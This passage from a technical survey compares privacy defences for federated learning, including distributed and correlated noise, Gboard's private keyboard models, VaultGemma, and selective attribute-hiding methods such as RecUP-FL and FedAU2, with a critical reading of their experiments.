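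Distributed noise closes that gap. Each of K clients adds noise with standard deviation zC/√K before masking, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation zC. The averaged noise is then as small as central noise, but no server holds the noiseless sum. With z = 1 and 10,000 clients, each client's share of the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01C per parameter. This would protect a client very little if the server could read its update alone, so the masks and the noise depend on each other. If a fifth of the clients drop out or reveal their shares to the server, the remaining noise has 89% of the planned standard deviation and ρ rises by a quarter. Designers can allow for this by making every share slightly larger. According to Daly and colleagues, Google combined secure aggregation with distributed noise in its earlier system.

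Secure aggregation without noise leaves the sum exposed. A server could run two rounds with the same clients, except for one left out of the second, and compare the sums. Every client also receives the resulting model, and Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *United We Defend* that attackers can still infer membership from it.

### Noise that cancels between clients

Bai and colleagues propose noise that hides individual updates and then vanishes from the average. Some of the clients form a coalition, for instance several devices with one owner or several hospitals under one administration. Before training, a coordinator draws a random number δ′ₖ for each member k, and then adjusts the numbers so that their weighted sum is zero. If $w_k$ is the weight of client k in the server's average, the adjusted noise is

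$$\delta_k = \delta'_k - \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j^2}\sum_j w_j\,\delta'_j$$

This is a projection that removes the part of the noise along the vector of client weights, which is the only part that would reach the average. For two clients with equal weights and noise draws of 0.3 and 0.1, it gives 0.1 and −0.1.

Each client adds noise only to the last layers of the network, which most directly determine the predictions. Bai and colleagues perturbed 1% of the parameters for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes), 20% for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 30% for TinyImageNet (200 classes). As they describe it, a client adds the same number to all the selected parameters. If so, the differences between those parameters stay visible to the server.

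The noise is one part of the defence. Clients also train on only some of their classes in each round and later bring back the most useful examples they had left out. With ten clients and CIFAR-100, the average AUC of seven membership attacks fell from 0.77 to 0.52 when two clients used the defence, and to 0.51 when five did. Accuracy, originally 46%, fell by one percentage point in the first case and three in the second.

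Most of this protection comes from training on less data. A separate test with five defenders used SeqMIA, an attack that follows a record's loss and confidence over many rounds. Restricting the classes cut the attack's AUC from 0.89 to 0.59 without any noise. Restoring examples recovered two points of accuracy but raised the AUC to 0.64, and adding noise then lowered it to 0.59 again.

An attacker who can identify the coalition can avoid the noise by averaging its members' models before attacking. Against this attack, five defenders on CIFAR-100 reduced SeqMIA's AUC only from 0.70 to 0.66. Bai and colleagues emphasise that the attack still identified very few training-set members at a low false-alarm rate.

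They assume that all members are honest, and they did not test what happens when one drops out. By the formula, if client $j$ disappears after the coordinator has assigned the noise, the others' noise adds up to $-w_j\delta_j$ instead of zero, and this remainder enters the shared model. If everyone except client $j$ colludes with the server, they can calculate $\delta_j$ exactly and remove it. In a coalition of two, a single dishonest partner is enough, and a dishonest coordinator can expose every member because it knows all the noise. Even when all members are honest and none drops out, the average contains no noise, so the method gives no differential privacy for the shared model.

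### Noise correlated across rounds

DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) slows the build-up of noise in the model by subtracting part of each round's noise in later rounds.

Suppose the server adds $Z_1$ in the first round and $Z_2 - \tfrac12 Z_1$ in the second, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent and each have variance 1. After two rounds the model contains $\tfrac12 Z_1 + Z_2$, which has variance 1.25 instead of the 2 it would have without the subtraction. But the subtraction also lets an observer combine the two releases to get a second noisy view of the first round's updates. To keep the same privacy guarantee when each client takes part once, the server has to raise the variance of both $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ by a factor of 1.25. The final variance is then 1.56, which is still below 2.

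For many rounds, let row t of a matrix X hold the sum of the clipped updates in round t, and let A be the triangular matrix of ones that turns these rows into running totals. The designer writes A as a product BC and adds independent noise Z to CX. The released running totals are

$$B(CX + Z) = A\,(X + C^{-1}Z)$$

The matrix C⁻¹ determines how much of the earlier noise each round subtracts, and the size of C's columns determines how much noise is needed for privacy. The designer chooses C to keep the accumulated error small. The oldest version, tree aggregation, arranges the rounds as a binary tree. With 1,024 rounds and one participation per client, its accumulated noise is at most about 10.5 times the noise needed for a single round, compared with 32 times for independent noise.

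DP-FTRL also suits phones because it only requires each device to wait a minimum number of rounds before participating again, which a timer on the phone can enforce. Earlier methods relied on picking clients at random in every round, but a phone can train only while it is charging, idle and on an unmetered connection.

*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that replacing tree aggregation with a banded matrix strengthened privacy in one production model, cutting ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with everything else unchanged. But the banded method requires a good estimate of the number of rounds and of the gap between participations, and memory for hundreds or thousands of copies of the model's noise. The paper's method, BLT (buffered linear Toeplitz), keeps only a few decaying running totals of past noise and subtracts a multiple of each in every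 round. On a public next-word task built from Stack Overflow posts, BLT reached 23.1% accuracy at ε = 2, against 23.2% for the banded matrix and 22.5% for an idealised form of tree aggregation. At ε = 8 the figures were 24.9%, 24.9% and 24.5%.

### Adaptive clipping bounds

A clipping bound C far above the typical update adds needless noise. Adaptive clipping adjusts C during training. Each client sends one extra bit to report whether its update is shorter than C, and the server computes a noisy share b of clients for which this is true. To keep C near the median, the server multiplies it in each round by

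$$e^{-0.2\,(b - 0.5)}$$

If 80% of updates are shorter than the clipping bound C, the bound shrinks by 6%. The extra bit each client sends to report whether its update is shorter than C barely weakens privacy when there are thousands of clients. But tree aggregation assumes a fixed C, so Xu and colleagues changed the bound only when they restarted the tree, about every thousand rounds.

In practice, a fixed clipping bound worked as well as an adaptive one or slightly better. One adaptive run, for German, made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. The final approach used adaptive clipping in small trials with 500 clients to find a suitable bound, then fixed that bound for the full run. Adaptive clipping saves tuning but doesn't remove the trade-off between bias and noise, since a bound at the median still clips half the clients' updates.

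### Public data and fewer trained parameters

Pretraining on public data reduces T, the number of private rounds. Xu and colleagues pretrained their keyboard models on text from public web pages and needed about 1,000 fewer rounds to reach a given accuracy. Adding more public text eventually stopped helping, so they used only half of the collection.

Pretraining a model on text that resembles what people type on phones gives it a better starting point. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used large language models to filter, rewrite and generate such text. They report relative improvements of 19.0% and 22.8% in next-word prediction accuracy on real Gboard data, compared with a model pretrained on a standard public dataset.

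Another approach is to reduce d, the number of parameters that receive noise. Low-rank adapters leave a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and train a small correction UV, where U is tall and thin and V is short and wide. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 16,000 trainable parameters instead of a million, which makes the noise vector about eight times shorter. The gain in accuracy may be smaller, because the harm from noise also depends on the curvature of the loss. If both U and V are noisy, their product contains noise multiplied by noise, and averaging U and V separately doesn't give the average of the clients' corrections UV. Fixing V and training only U avoids both problems but allows fewer corrections.

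A related method keeps all the parameters but restricts the update to a few directions. If gradients lie close to a subspace of k dimensions, the server can project the noisy average onto it. This shortens the noise from zC√d/K to zC√k/K, a factor of 100 for a million parameters and k = 100. The projection also removes any signal outside the subspace, so a gradient with 80% of its squared length in the subspace keeps 89% of its length. The designer has to find the subspace from public data or use part of the privacy budget to find it.

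### Results from Gboard

Gboard's models show how much these remedies can achieve together. In February 2022 Google deployed a Spanish next-word model with ρ = 0.81, which *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes as the first formal guarantee in production. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) report later improvements for Spanish in Spain. Pretraining and longer gaps between participations, among other changes, reduced ε from 8.9 to 5.37. A matrix mechanism alone then reduced it to 3.42, without using more devices per round.

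McMahan, Xu and Zhang report accuracy and privacy for another set of keyboard models with about 6.4 million parameters, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Language and estimated devices | Clients per round | Noise mechanism | Next-word accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil (16.6 million) | 6,500 | Banded matrix | 13.77% | 1.32 |
| | 6,500 | BLT | 13.86% | 1.25 |
| | 12,000 | BLT | 13.96% | 0.98 |
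| Indonesian, Indonesia (8.9 million) | 6,500 | Tree | 5.80% | 9.29 |
| | 6,500 | BLT | 5.87% | 3.93 |
| Spanish, Spain (4.2 million) | 6,500 | Banded matrix | 14.07% | 4.82 |
| | 6,500 | BLT | 13.98% | 3.46 |
| Portuguese, Portugal (0.83 million) | 3,000 | Tree | 13.58% | 11.27 |
| | 3,000 | BLT | 13.76% | 10.19 |
| | 6,000 | BLT | 13.66% | 8.19 |

Within each language, accuracy hardly changes while ε falls. Part of Portugal's last improvement comes from stopping after 320 rounds instead of 430. Its ε is still about eight times Brazil's, because Portugal has a twentieth as many devices.

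The table doesn't include a model trained without privacy, but Xu and colleagues compared some of their private models with non-private ones in live tests. In US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, the private next-word models were 0.1 to 0.4% more accurate in relative terms than the non-private neural networks they replaced. The tests show that Google could add a formal privacy guarantee without making the product noticeably worse. They don't isolate the effect of noise on accuracy, because the new models may also differ from the old ones in other ways.

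The newest results come from the secure-hardware system that Daly and colleagues announced in October 2026. In the old system, the gap between a phone's participations depended on when phones were available. The new one collects the encrypted data before planning the rounds, so every device can take part equally often and with the longest possible gaps. It can also fit the correlated noise to that schedule. Daly and colleagues report that Gboard models train faster and reach better accuracy with smaller privacy budgets than before. The system also prevents an operator from rerunning finished rounds and averaging the results to cancel out the noise.

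### VaultGemma and the cost at a billion parameters

Keyboard models are tiny by current standards. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with a billion parameters entirely under differential privacy, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They trained it in a data centre, not by federated learning, but the noise is calculated in the same way. With z = 0.614 and about 518,000 text sequences per batch, the averaged noise has a length of roughly 0.04C, compared with 19C for a batch of 1,000. They ran 100,000 steps at the larger batch size on 2,048 specialised processors.

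The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which is much less than everything one person wrote. Training could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. When Sinha and colleagues prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages, they found no case where it reproduced the rest. Every earlier non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages.

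VaultGemma was considerably less capable than the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size, scoring 51.8% against 71.3% on easy school science questions and 11.2% against 39.8% on general-knowledge questions. Sinha and colleagues put it roughly level with non-private models from five years earlier, such as GPT-2. They trained it from scratch because private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, and the model may already have memorised personal details from public web pages. The same objection applies to the public pretraining that Gboard's models rely on.

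### Small groups and large values of ε

A group of five hospitals cannot recruit thousands more. If they took part in 100 rounds with independent noise and Gboard's ratio of z to K, about 0.001, each hospital's ρ would be around 1.7 million, which provides no protection. Bai and colleagues tested a private baseline with ten clients on CIFAR-100. Although the baseline added only weak noise, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points from 46%, and SeqMIA still reached an AUC of 0.98. Protecting single records is easier than protecting whole hospitals, but it doesn't prevent attribute inference.

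A different objection is that the privacy guarantees in large deployments can be weak. As of February 2024, ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69 across more than 30 Gboard models. If δ is ignored, a client's data can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 2.7 at the lowest ε and about 880,000 at the highest. Xu and Zhang call ε = 10 reasonable and ε = 1 strong, but a factor in the thousands rules out very little. Each figure also covers only one device and one model, so the privacy losses add up for someone whose phone helps to train several models. Xu and colleagues also leave out the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning.

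Xu and Zhang answer that ε is a worst-case limit, and that tests with actual attacks suggest the models are more private than it implies. Xu and colleagues add that all their models have a lower ρ than the 2.6 or more that the US Census Bureau used. But relying on attack tests weakens the case for a uniform guarantee, because confidence in the model at ε = 10 then rests largely on known attacks having failed, which is the same kind of evidence that selective defences offer.

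## The case for protecting only the attributes a user chooses

Selective defences offer no formal guarantee against untested attacks, so they don't have to hide everything. One design lets each client choose which attributes to hide, such as race or age, and then alters its updates to mislead anyone who tries to infer them. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed this design in *RecUP-FL* and describe it as the first such defence for federated learning. They report that it raises the shared model's loss much less than random noise does for the same reduction in attack success.

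### The argument for letting users choose

Cui and colleagues cite a user study of photographs by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2017), in which most participants considered exposure of a fingerprint an extreme violation of privacy and minded exposure of their nationality least. The study is good evidence that some attributes are more sensitive than others, but weaker evidence that people differ in which ones they want protected, because most participants agreed. If everyone agreed, a fixed list of protected attributes would be enough, and users would not need to choose. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* gives a plausible example of a client with an existing illness who wants stricter protection than others do, though this illustrates the difference rather than measuring it.

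The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also sets stricter conditions for special categories of data such as race, health and religion, and Cui and colleagues conclude that other data need no extra protection. However, the regulation requires appropriate security for all personal data. The attributes a user chooses can differ a good deal from the legal categories. For example, Cui and colleagues also let users hide age and gender, which are not special categories.

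The third argument is that selective perturbation can preserve more accuracy. Uniform noise obscures everything in an update, including the information the task requires. A model that recognises spoken digits has to learn how people pronounce "seven", but not who is speaking. If these two kinds of information lie in different directions within the update, a defence can obscure the speaker's identity while leaving the pronunciation information largely intact. This is harder when the protected attribute is correlated with the task.

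### From AttriGuard to model updates

Attackers who use a classifier to infer attributes are exposed to a well-known weakness: a small, carefully chosen change to a classifier's input can change its output. Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, were the first to use this weakness to protect privacy. They worked with app ratings instead of model updates, using data from 16,238 Google Play users who had rated an average of 23 apps each. The attacker tried to infer which of 25 cities a user had lived in. A neural network was right 39% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city.

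AttriGuard runs on the user's device and uses its own classifier, trained on data from people who disclose their city. For each of the 25 cities, it looks for the fewest rating changes that make the classifier predict that city, repeatedly changing the most influential rating until the prediction switches. It then picks one of the 25 altered versions at random, with probabilities that keep the expected number of changes within a limit. With about four changed ratings per user, most attacks did little better than always guessing the most common city.

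The defence works without a copy of the attacker's classifier, because two classifiers that learn the same relationship tend to make similar mistakes, and a change that misleads one often misleads the other. When Jia and Gong trained the defender's and attacker's classifiers on separate groups of users, the attack was still less than 15% accurate. A local differential privacy method had to change the ratings far more to reduce the attack's accuracy by the same amount. Jia and Gong point out that this method has a broader goal, which is to make any two complete rating records hard to tell apart, whatever the attacker wants to know.

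Applying this idea to federated learning raises two difficulties. Jia and Gong assumed that a user publishes their ratings once, and noted that an attacker who sees a history of releases could learn more. A client in federated learning sends a new update every round. The defence also has to keep a model useful for the many people who share it, whereas changing an app rating mainly affects one person's recommendations.

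### How RecUP-FL computes a perturbation

Before training starts, the user lists the attributes to hide. For each one, the client stores 20 substitute attackers, which are small pre-trained neural networks that predict the attribute from a model update. The client needs substitutes because it cannot see or query the real attacker's classifier.

The basic operation is the fast gradient sign method. The client computes how a substitute's error would change if each number in the update rose slightly. It then raises every number for which the error would grow and lowers every number for which it would shrink, all by the same amount. In each round, the client first computes its ordinary update Δ. To hide an attribute with true value a, it then does the following:

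1. It picks Q = 5 of the 20 substitutes at random and calls them $S_1, \dots, S_5$.
2. In the meta-train stage, it sets $u_0 = \Delta$ and takes a small step against each of the first four substitutes in turn:

$$u_q = u_{q-1} + \frac{\kappa}{Q}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_u\, \ell(S_q(u_{q-1}), a)\big), \qquad q = 1, \dots, Q-1$$

3. In the meta-test stage, it computes a full step against the fifth substitute from the point it has reached:

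$$v = \kappa\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_u\, \ell(S_Q(u_{Q-1}), a)\big)$$

4. It discards the four small steps and adds only v to the update.
5. It repeats steps 1 to 4 until it has done them ten times, each time starting from the altered update and drawing five substitutes afresh.

Here ℓ is the substitute's loss when a is the right answer, and κ is the perturbation budget. The client uses the four small steps only to find the point at which it computes the fifth. Cui and colleagues borrow this from meta-learning, in which a model learns from several tasks how to adapt to a new one. They want the change to still work on a classifier that was not used to construct it. A parameter can move by up to 10κ if all ten signs agree, but by only about 3κ if they are random.

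If the user lists several attributes, the client runs the procedure separately for each one. Let $\Delta^{(m)}$ be the altered update for attribute m, and $\gamma_m$ a weight between 0 and 1 that the user assigns to it. The client then sends

$$\Delta + \sum_m \gamma_m \left(\Delta^{(m)} - \Delta\right)$$

The server averages these updates as usual and needs no new software.

### Why the direction matters

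Suppose the attacker's classifier is linear. It computes a score θ·u + b from the update u and answers "female" if the score is positive and "male" otherwise. The shortest change that switches the answer points straight at the boundary between the two answers. Its length is

$$r = \frac{|\theta \cdot u + b|}{\lVert \theta \rVert_2}$$

Random noise usually has only a small component towards or away from the boundary. If noise of length R has a random direction in d dimensions, that component has a standard deviation of only R/√d. For its size to typically be about r, the distance to the boundary, the noise must be about r√d long. Even then, the noise switches the answer only about one time in six, because the component must both point towards the boundary and be at least r long.

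*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves the √d relationship for linear classifiers, up to constant factors, and extends it to boundaries that curve only slightly. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) confirms the same scaling for Gaussian noise, which differential privacy usually adds. The income model in the RecUP-FL experiments has 5,251 parameters, so √d is about 72. For a model with 67,716 parameters, it is about 260.

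These factors are only order-of-magnitude estimates. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that, in a linear example with 2,500 inputs, where √d is 50, random noise has to be at least 15 times as long as the best directed change. This factor is smaller than 50 because the noise has to change only about 1% of the answers.

The sign step doesn't move in quite the best direction, because it changes every parameter by the same amount instead of in proportion to its weight in θ. It achieves about 80% of the effect of the best change of the same length if the weights follow a normal distribution, and much less if a few large weights dominate.

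The client keeps some of its advantage even if it knows the attacker's classifier only imperfectly. Suppose the direction that the client finds has a cosine of only 0.1 with the best direction against the real classifier, an angle of about 84°. A tenth of the advantage remains, so with 67,716 parameters the change is still about 26 times as effective as random noise. In a related result, Fawzi and colleagues found that someone who can search only a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions can still switch a classifier's answer with a change about ten times the minimum length.

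None of this applies directly to a random forest, which compares individual inputs with thresholds and has no smooth decision boundary. An attacker can also retrain on altered updates, which moves the boundary.

### Which parameters the perturbation changes

Cui and colleagues explain their results by saying that RecUP-FL perturbs only the neurons that carry more sensitive information and preserves those that matter for the task. Their formulas don't support this. For example, if a linear classifier has weights θ = (0.5, −0.01, 2) and the budget is κ = 0.1, a sign step to lower the score changes the three parameters by −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. The second parameter changes as much as the others but contributes only 0.001 of the 0.251 drop in the score.

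The perturbation leaves a parameter unchanged only if its derivative is exactly zero. Many parameters could have zero derivatives if the substitutes use max-pooling, which divides the update into blocks and passes on only the largest value in each. The attackers in the experiments use max-pooling, and the substitutes probably do too, since each takes up only about 45 MB. The face model has roughly a million parameters, and a substitute that took all of them as input would need more than 400 MB for its first layer alone. With max-pooling, the perturbation would change only one parameter per block in any one step. But the largest value in a block need not be the one that reveals most about the attribute.

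The procedure doesn't identify the parameters that matter for the task either. Cui and colleagues state a second objective, to keep the shared model's loss low, but no step of the algorithm computes the task's loss. The only protection for the task is a small κ. RecUP-FL selects a direction, given by the pattern of plus and minus signs. The task's loss increases little if that direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions in which the loss rises steeply, as unrelated directions usually are in a space with thousands of dimensions.

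### Attack success and loss in the experiments

Cui and colleagues used four datasets.

| Dataset | Task of the shared model | Attribute to hide |
|---|---|---|
| AudioMNIST (speech) | Recognise a spoken digit | Speaker group, by gender and native or non-native English |
| Adult (income records) | Predict income above or below $50,000 | Race |
| LFW (photographs of faces) | Detect a smile | Race, and in some tests up to four more |
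| CelebA (photographs of faces) | Recognise gender | Age |

They tested four attackers on the first three datasets: a neural network with the same structure as the substitutes, a deeper network, a support vector machine and a random forest. They compared RecUP-FL with Gaussian noise, Laplace noise, gradient sparsification (which sets the smallest entries of the update to zero) and Soteria (which removes parts of one layer's update to prevent reconstruction of the data). They varied the strength of each defence and plotted attack success against the loss of the shared model.

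On the LFW faces, RecUP-FL reduced the first attacker's success by 33.18% in the first round, while the other defences reduced it by only 6.35% at the same loss of about 0.53. On speech, RecUP-FL brought that attacker's success below 30% with little effect on the model's performance, while the others left it at around 70%. With RecUP-FL, the deeper network inferred race correctly from income updates only 29.79% of the time in the first round, with almost no rise in loss. Against the random forest on the income data, however, RecUP-FL did only about as well as Gaussian noise.

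The success rates on the income data are lower than an attacker could achieve without seeing any update. The Adult dataset lists about 85% of people as white, so unless the researchers rebalanced it, an attacker who always guesses "white" is right about that often. A success rate near 30% means the defence makes the classifier systematically wrong, because every step pushes its prediction away from the true answer. A sensible attacker would ignore such a classifier and guess the most common value, so the curves overstate the protection wherever they fall below the success rate of that guess. AttriGuard's random choice of a city avoids this systematic error.

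Cui and colleagues tested whether the meta-learning procedure improves on simpler methods. In the tenth round on LFW, a single sign step against one random substitute left attack success at about 53%. A version that takes steps against several substitutes and carries momentum from one to the next reduced it to 36% at the same loss, and RecUP-FL reduced it slightly further. Most of the gain seems to come from using several substitutes. Even with five stored substitutes instead of 20, RecUP-FL kept the deeper network's success below 50% at a loss of about 0.55, while Gaussian and Laplace noise left it above 60%.

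The same perturbations also made the training images harder to reconstruct. In the first round on LFW, the error in the reconstructed faces was 8.2 times as large as with Gaussian noise, at nearly the same loss. On CelebA, it was two to three times as large as with the next best defence.

### Hiding several attributes at once

With race and age weighted equally on LFW, RecUP-FL still protected both attributes better than the other defences did. At a loss of 0.55, attack success on one attribute was half what it was with Laplace noise. Giving race more weight made race harder to infer and age easier. Race became slightly harder to infer even when its weight was zero, if the perturbation was large, which Cui and colleagues attribute to correlation between the two attributes.

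A further experiment increased the number of hidden attributes from one to five by adding gender, glasses and hair. Each addition weakened the protection of race. With five attributes hidden, the attack still guessed race correctly 65% of the time at a loss of 0.55, compared with about 75% under Soteria.

Geometry explains much of this. Suppose the perturbations for five attributes are equally long, point in unrelated directions and each have a weight of one fifth. The push against each attribute's classifier falls to a fifth of its full strength, but the combined perturbation is still 1/√5, or 45%, as long as the perturbation for a single attribute. To restore the full push against all five, the perturbation must be √5, or about 2.2, times as long as for one attribute. Under the curvature formula for random noise, the rise in loss would be five times as large. Cui and colleagues accept this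 limit and recommend the traditional defences to users who want to hide nearly everything.

In one of these comparisons, the shared model may have been almost useless. RecUP-FL reduced the success rate for age to about 20%, while the others stayed above 30%, but its loss was then 0.68. If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, it is barely better than the 0.69 of a smile detector that gives every photograph a probability of 50%. Accuracy figures would have made this clear, but Cui and colleagues report utility only as loss.

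### How much the comparison establishes

Cui and colleagues tested static attackers, which were trained on undefended updates and never saw a perturbed update before they had to classify one. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* that adaptive attackers easily bypass most such heuristic defences. The substitutes also learned from the same data as the attackers, which was the clients' own data. AttriGuard's test with separate groups of users suggests that this overlap helps the defence only a little, but that test concerned app ratings.

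Each client held only one record in most of the tests. A phone or a hospital holds many records, which often share the attribute, as when every recording on a phone comes from the same speaker. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues found that attacks become more successful as the batch grows if all its records share the attribute, so attacking a client with only one record is harder.

The random-noise baselines are also weaker than the label "differential privacy" suggests. On speech, the strongest Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, with a clipping bound C of 20 or slightly more. The textbook formula for the Gaussian mechanism is

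$$\varepsilon = \frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}$$

With C = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ε ≈ 194 for a single round. But the formula is valid only for ε below 1, and here it understates the privacy loss. The noise multiplier z = 0.025 gives a zCDP parameter ρ of 800, which converts to an ε of about 990. Neither value offers a meaningful guarantee. On the income data, C was the same and σ was at most 0.1, so the guarantee was even weaker.

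The LFW settings were at the other extreme, with a clipping bound between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³ and σ again as high as 0.5. At C = 10⁻³ and σ = 0.5, one round would satisfy ε ≈ 0.01, but the noise on a single parameter would typically be 500 times as large as the norm of the whole clipped update. If the raw gradients had norms much larger than 10⁻³, clipping alone would also have removed most of the signal. Better-chosen bounds might have made the baselines more competitive.

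None of this undermines the main observation that a directed change can mislead a given classifier with a much smaller perturbation than random noise requires, as the √d argument predicts. But the experiments don't compare RecUP-FL with a well-tuned private system like Gboard's, which adds noise to the sum of thousands of updates.

### Shifts that many clients share

Averaging shrinks independent noise, but it may not shrink directed perturbations, since clients with the same attribute value use the same substitutes and try to mislead them in the same way. If each of K clients adds a shift of length κ√d, and c is the average cosine between two clients' shifts, the average shift has length

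$$\kappa\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\,c}{K}}$$

With 100 clients and unrelated shifts (c = 0), averaging reduces the shift to a tenth of its original length. With c = 0.25, averaging reduces it only to about half, and when the shifts are identical, averaging does not shorten it at all.

When an attribute has two values, the effect of the defence on the averaged update depends on how evenly the population is split. In the simplest case, the defence shifts each parameter by κ in one direction for men and by κ in the opposite direction for women. With 50 men and 50 women the shifts cancel, but with 80 men and 20 women the average still shifts by 0.6κ. If this shift is the same every round, it moves each parameter by 60κ over 100 rounds. Independent noise with standard deviation κ on each client's parameters would move each one by only about κ over the same period.

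In practice, the clients' gradients counteract the drift as the model moves, so training settles away from where it otherwise would. This shift acts like clipping bias, which adding clients or rounds doesn't remove. Yan and colleagues proved something similar for clients that drop random blocks of their updates. Averaging helps when each client chooses its own blocks, but that benefit disappears if all clients drop the same ones.

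The only test with full training is fairly reassuring. Cui and colleagues divided the LFW photographs among 100 clients, with an average of 81 images each. Half of the clients hid race and the other half hid gender, with κ set to 0.01. When more than 80% of the clients took part in each round, the loss settled at around 0.42, about the same as without a defence. At this budget, the shifts evidently either cancelled or were too small to matter. Cancellation is more likely when clients hide two different attributes than when they all hide the same one. The test measured only loss, so it doesn't show how well κ = 0.01 protected clients with about 81 images each.

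### Time and memory on the client

RecUP-FL took 0.07 seconds per round on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 5.2 seconds for Soteria. Cui and colleagues estimate from the relative speeds of the chips that RecUP-FL would take 0.35 seconds on a recent iPhone and 0.41 seconds on a laptop.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. Twenty substitutes take about 900 MB, and each attribute needs its own set, so a user who hides five attributes would need around 4.5 GB. Someone also has to train the substitutes on updates labelled with each attribute. Users can therefore choose only attributes for which such data exists, and a rare illness may not be one of them.

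### Recommender systems built on user consent

Recommender systems can also let users choose which attributes to protect. These systems describe each user by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the person's tastes and often reveals gender or age as well. *User Consented Federated Recommender System Against Personalized Attribute Inference Attack* (Hu and Song, 2023) describes a system that lets users decide which attributes it may use and filters information about the others out of the embedding. Users who are willing to disclose an attribute help train the filter for it, so those who hide the attribute depend on them. In experiments on real-world datasets, Hu and Song found their system more efficient and flexible than the methods they compared it with.

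Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *FedAU2*, object that this design does not suit personal phones because it needs clients that each hold many users' data, such as organisations. In their method, each phone trains a small classifier to guess the user's attribute from the embedding, and adjusts the embedding to make the guess fail. The phone adjusts the embedding only when the classifier guesses correctly, which keeps training stable.

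They compared this with APM, a differential privacy defence that adds random noise to the model's parameters. The table shows their results for hiding gender in a MovieLens dataset with a million ratings. Ranking quality (NDCG@10) measures how near the top of a ten-item list the system places the right film, with 1 as the best score. They balanced the numbers of men and women, so an attacker who guesses at random is right 50% of the time.

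| Recommender | Defence | Ranking quality | Accuracy of gender inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedNCF | None | 0.390 | 70.3% |
| | APM | 0.308 | 61.8% |
| | FedAU2 | 0.352 | 51.4% |
| FedVAE | None | 0.417 | 72.0% |
| | APM | 0.301 | 66.7% |
| | FedAU2 | 0.399 | 55.4% |
| FedRAP | None | 0.238 | 70.9% |
| | APM | 0.227 | 66.2% |
| | FedAU2 | 0.244 | 62.8% |

Across all the datasets and attributes tested, ranking quality fell by 4.5% on average with FedAU2 and by 20% with APM. The attack was also a harder test of the defence than the one in the RecUP-FL experiments, because the attacker knew the attributes of 20% of the users and trained on their embeddings, which the defence had already altered. Gender remained fairly easy to infer on FedRAP, which spreads information about the user over a much larger set of numbers.

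FedAU2's defense also creates a privacy risk. To hide a user's gender, the phone trains a gender classifier on the user's true gender and uploads the classifier's update along with the rest. The server could infer the gender from that update with up to 90% accuracy. Li, Fang and colleagues reduced this to 58% by adding random noise inside the classifier. RecUP-FL avoids the problem because its substitutes arrive fully trained and never leave the device.

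## The case for adding noise only where the information leaks

RecUP-FL misleads the attacker's classifier without identifying which parameters leak information about a client. Other researchers try to find those parameters and alter only them. They argue that if a few layers account for most of the leak, adding equal noise to every parameter harms the model for little gain in privacy. In theory, altering only the parameters that leak can do far less harm to the model, but only if the task doesn't depend on them.

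### Finding the layers that leak

Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-wise Characterization of Latent Information Leakage in Federated Learning*, scored each layer of three image networks by how much its gradient reveals about an attribute. Their main score is usable information, which measures how much the gradient improves an attacker's predictions:

$$\hat I(G_l \to p) = \min_{f \in \mathcal V} \frac1n\sum_i -\log f[\varnothing](p_i) \;-\; \min_{f \in \mathcal V} \frac1n\sum_i -\log f[g_{l,i}](p_i)$$

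Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of classifiers the attacker can use, $p_i$ is the attribute of person i, $g_{l,i}$ is the gradient of layer l, and ∅ means the attacker sees no gradient. Suppose the attribute has two equally common values and the logarithms are base 2, so the first term is 1 bit. If the gradient lets the attacker give the true value a probability of 0.9 every time, the second term is 0.15 bits, and the layer contains 0.85 bits of usable information.

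Their other score requires no assumption about the attacker. It measures how strongly a layer's gradient responds to a change in the label, adjusted for the layer's size.

Both scores were highest in the first fully connected layer, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. In AlexNet and VGG11, two standard image networks, this layer follows the convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. Attacks on single layers were also most successful there. The pattern held for three collections of face photographs and, in a further test on VGG11, for age, gender and hair.

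Usable information and attack success unsurprisingly match, because both measure how well a classifier predicts the attribute. The sensitivity score is more independent, but it uses the main task's label as a stand-in for the private attribute. Mo and colleagues expect gradients to respond similarly to both. If they do, noise in the layers that leak most may also harm the main task most.

Layers other than the one that leaks most can leak information too. Melis and colleagues could still infer an author's region from a tenth of the parameters, so the same information can be present in many places. A single layer can also contain most of a model's parameters. In the standard version of VGG11, the first fully connected layer contains about three quarters of them, although the share is smaller in versions for small images.

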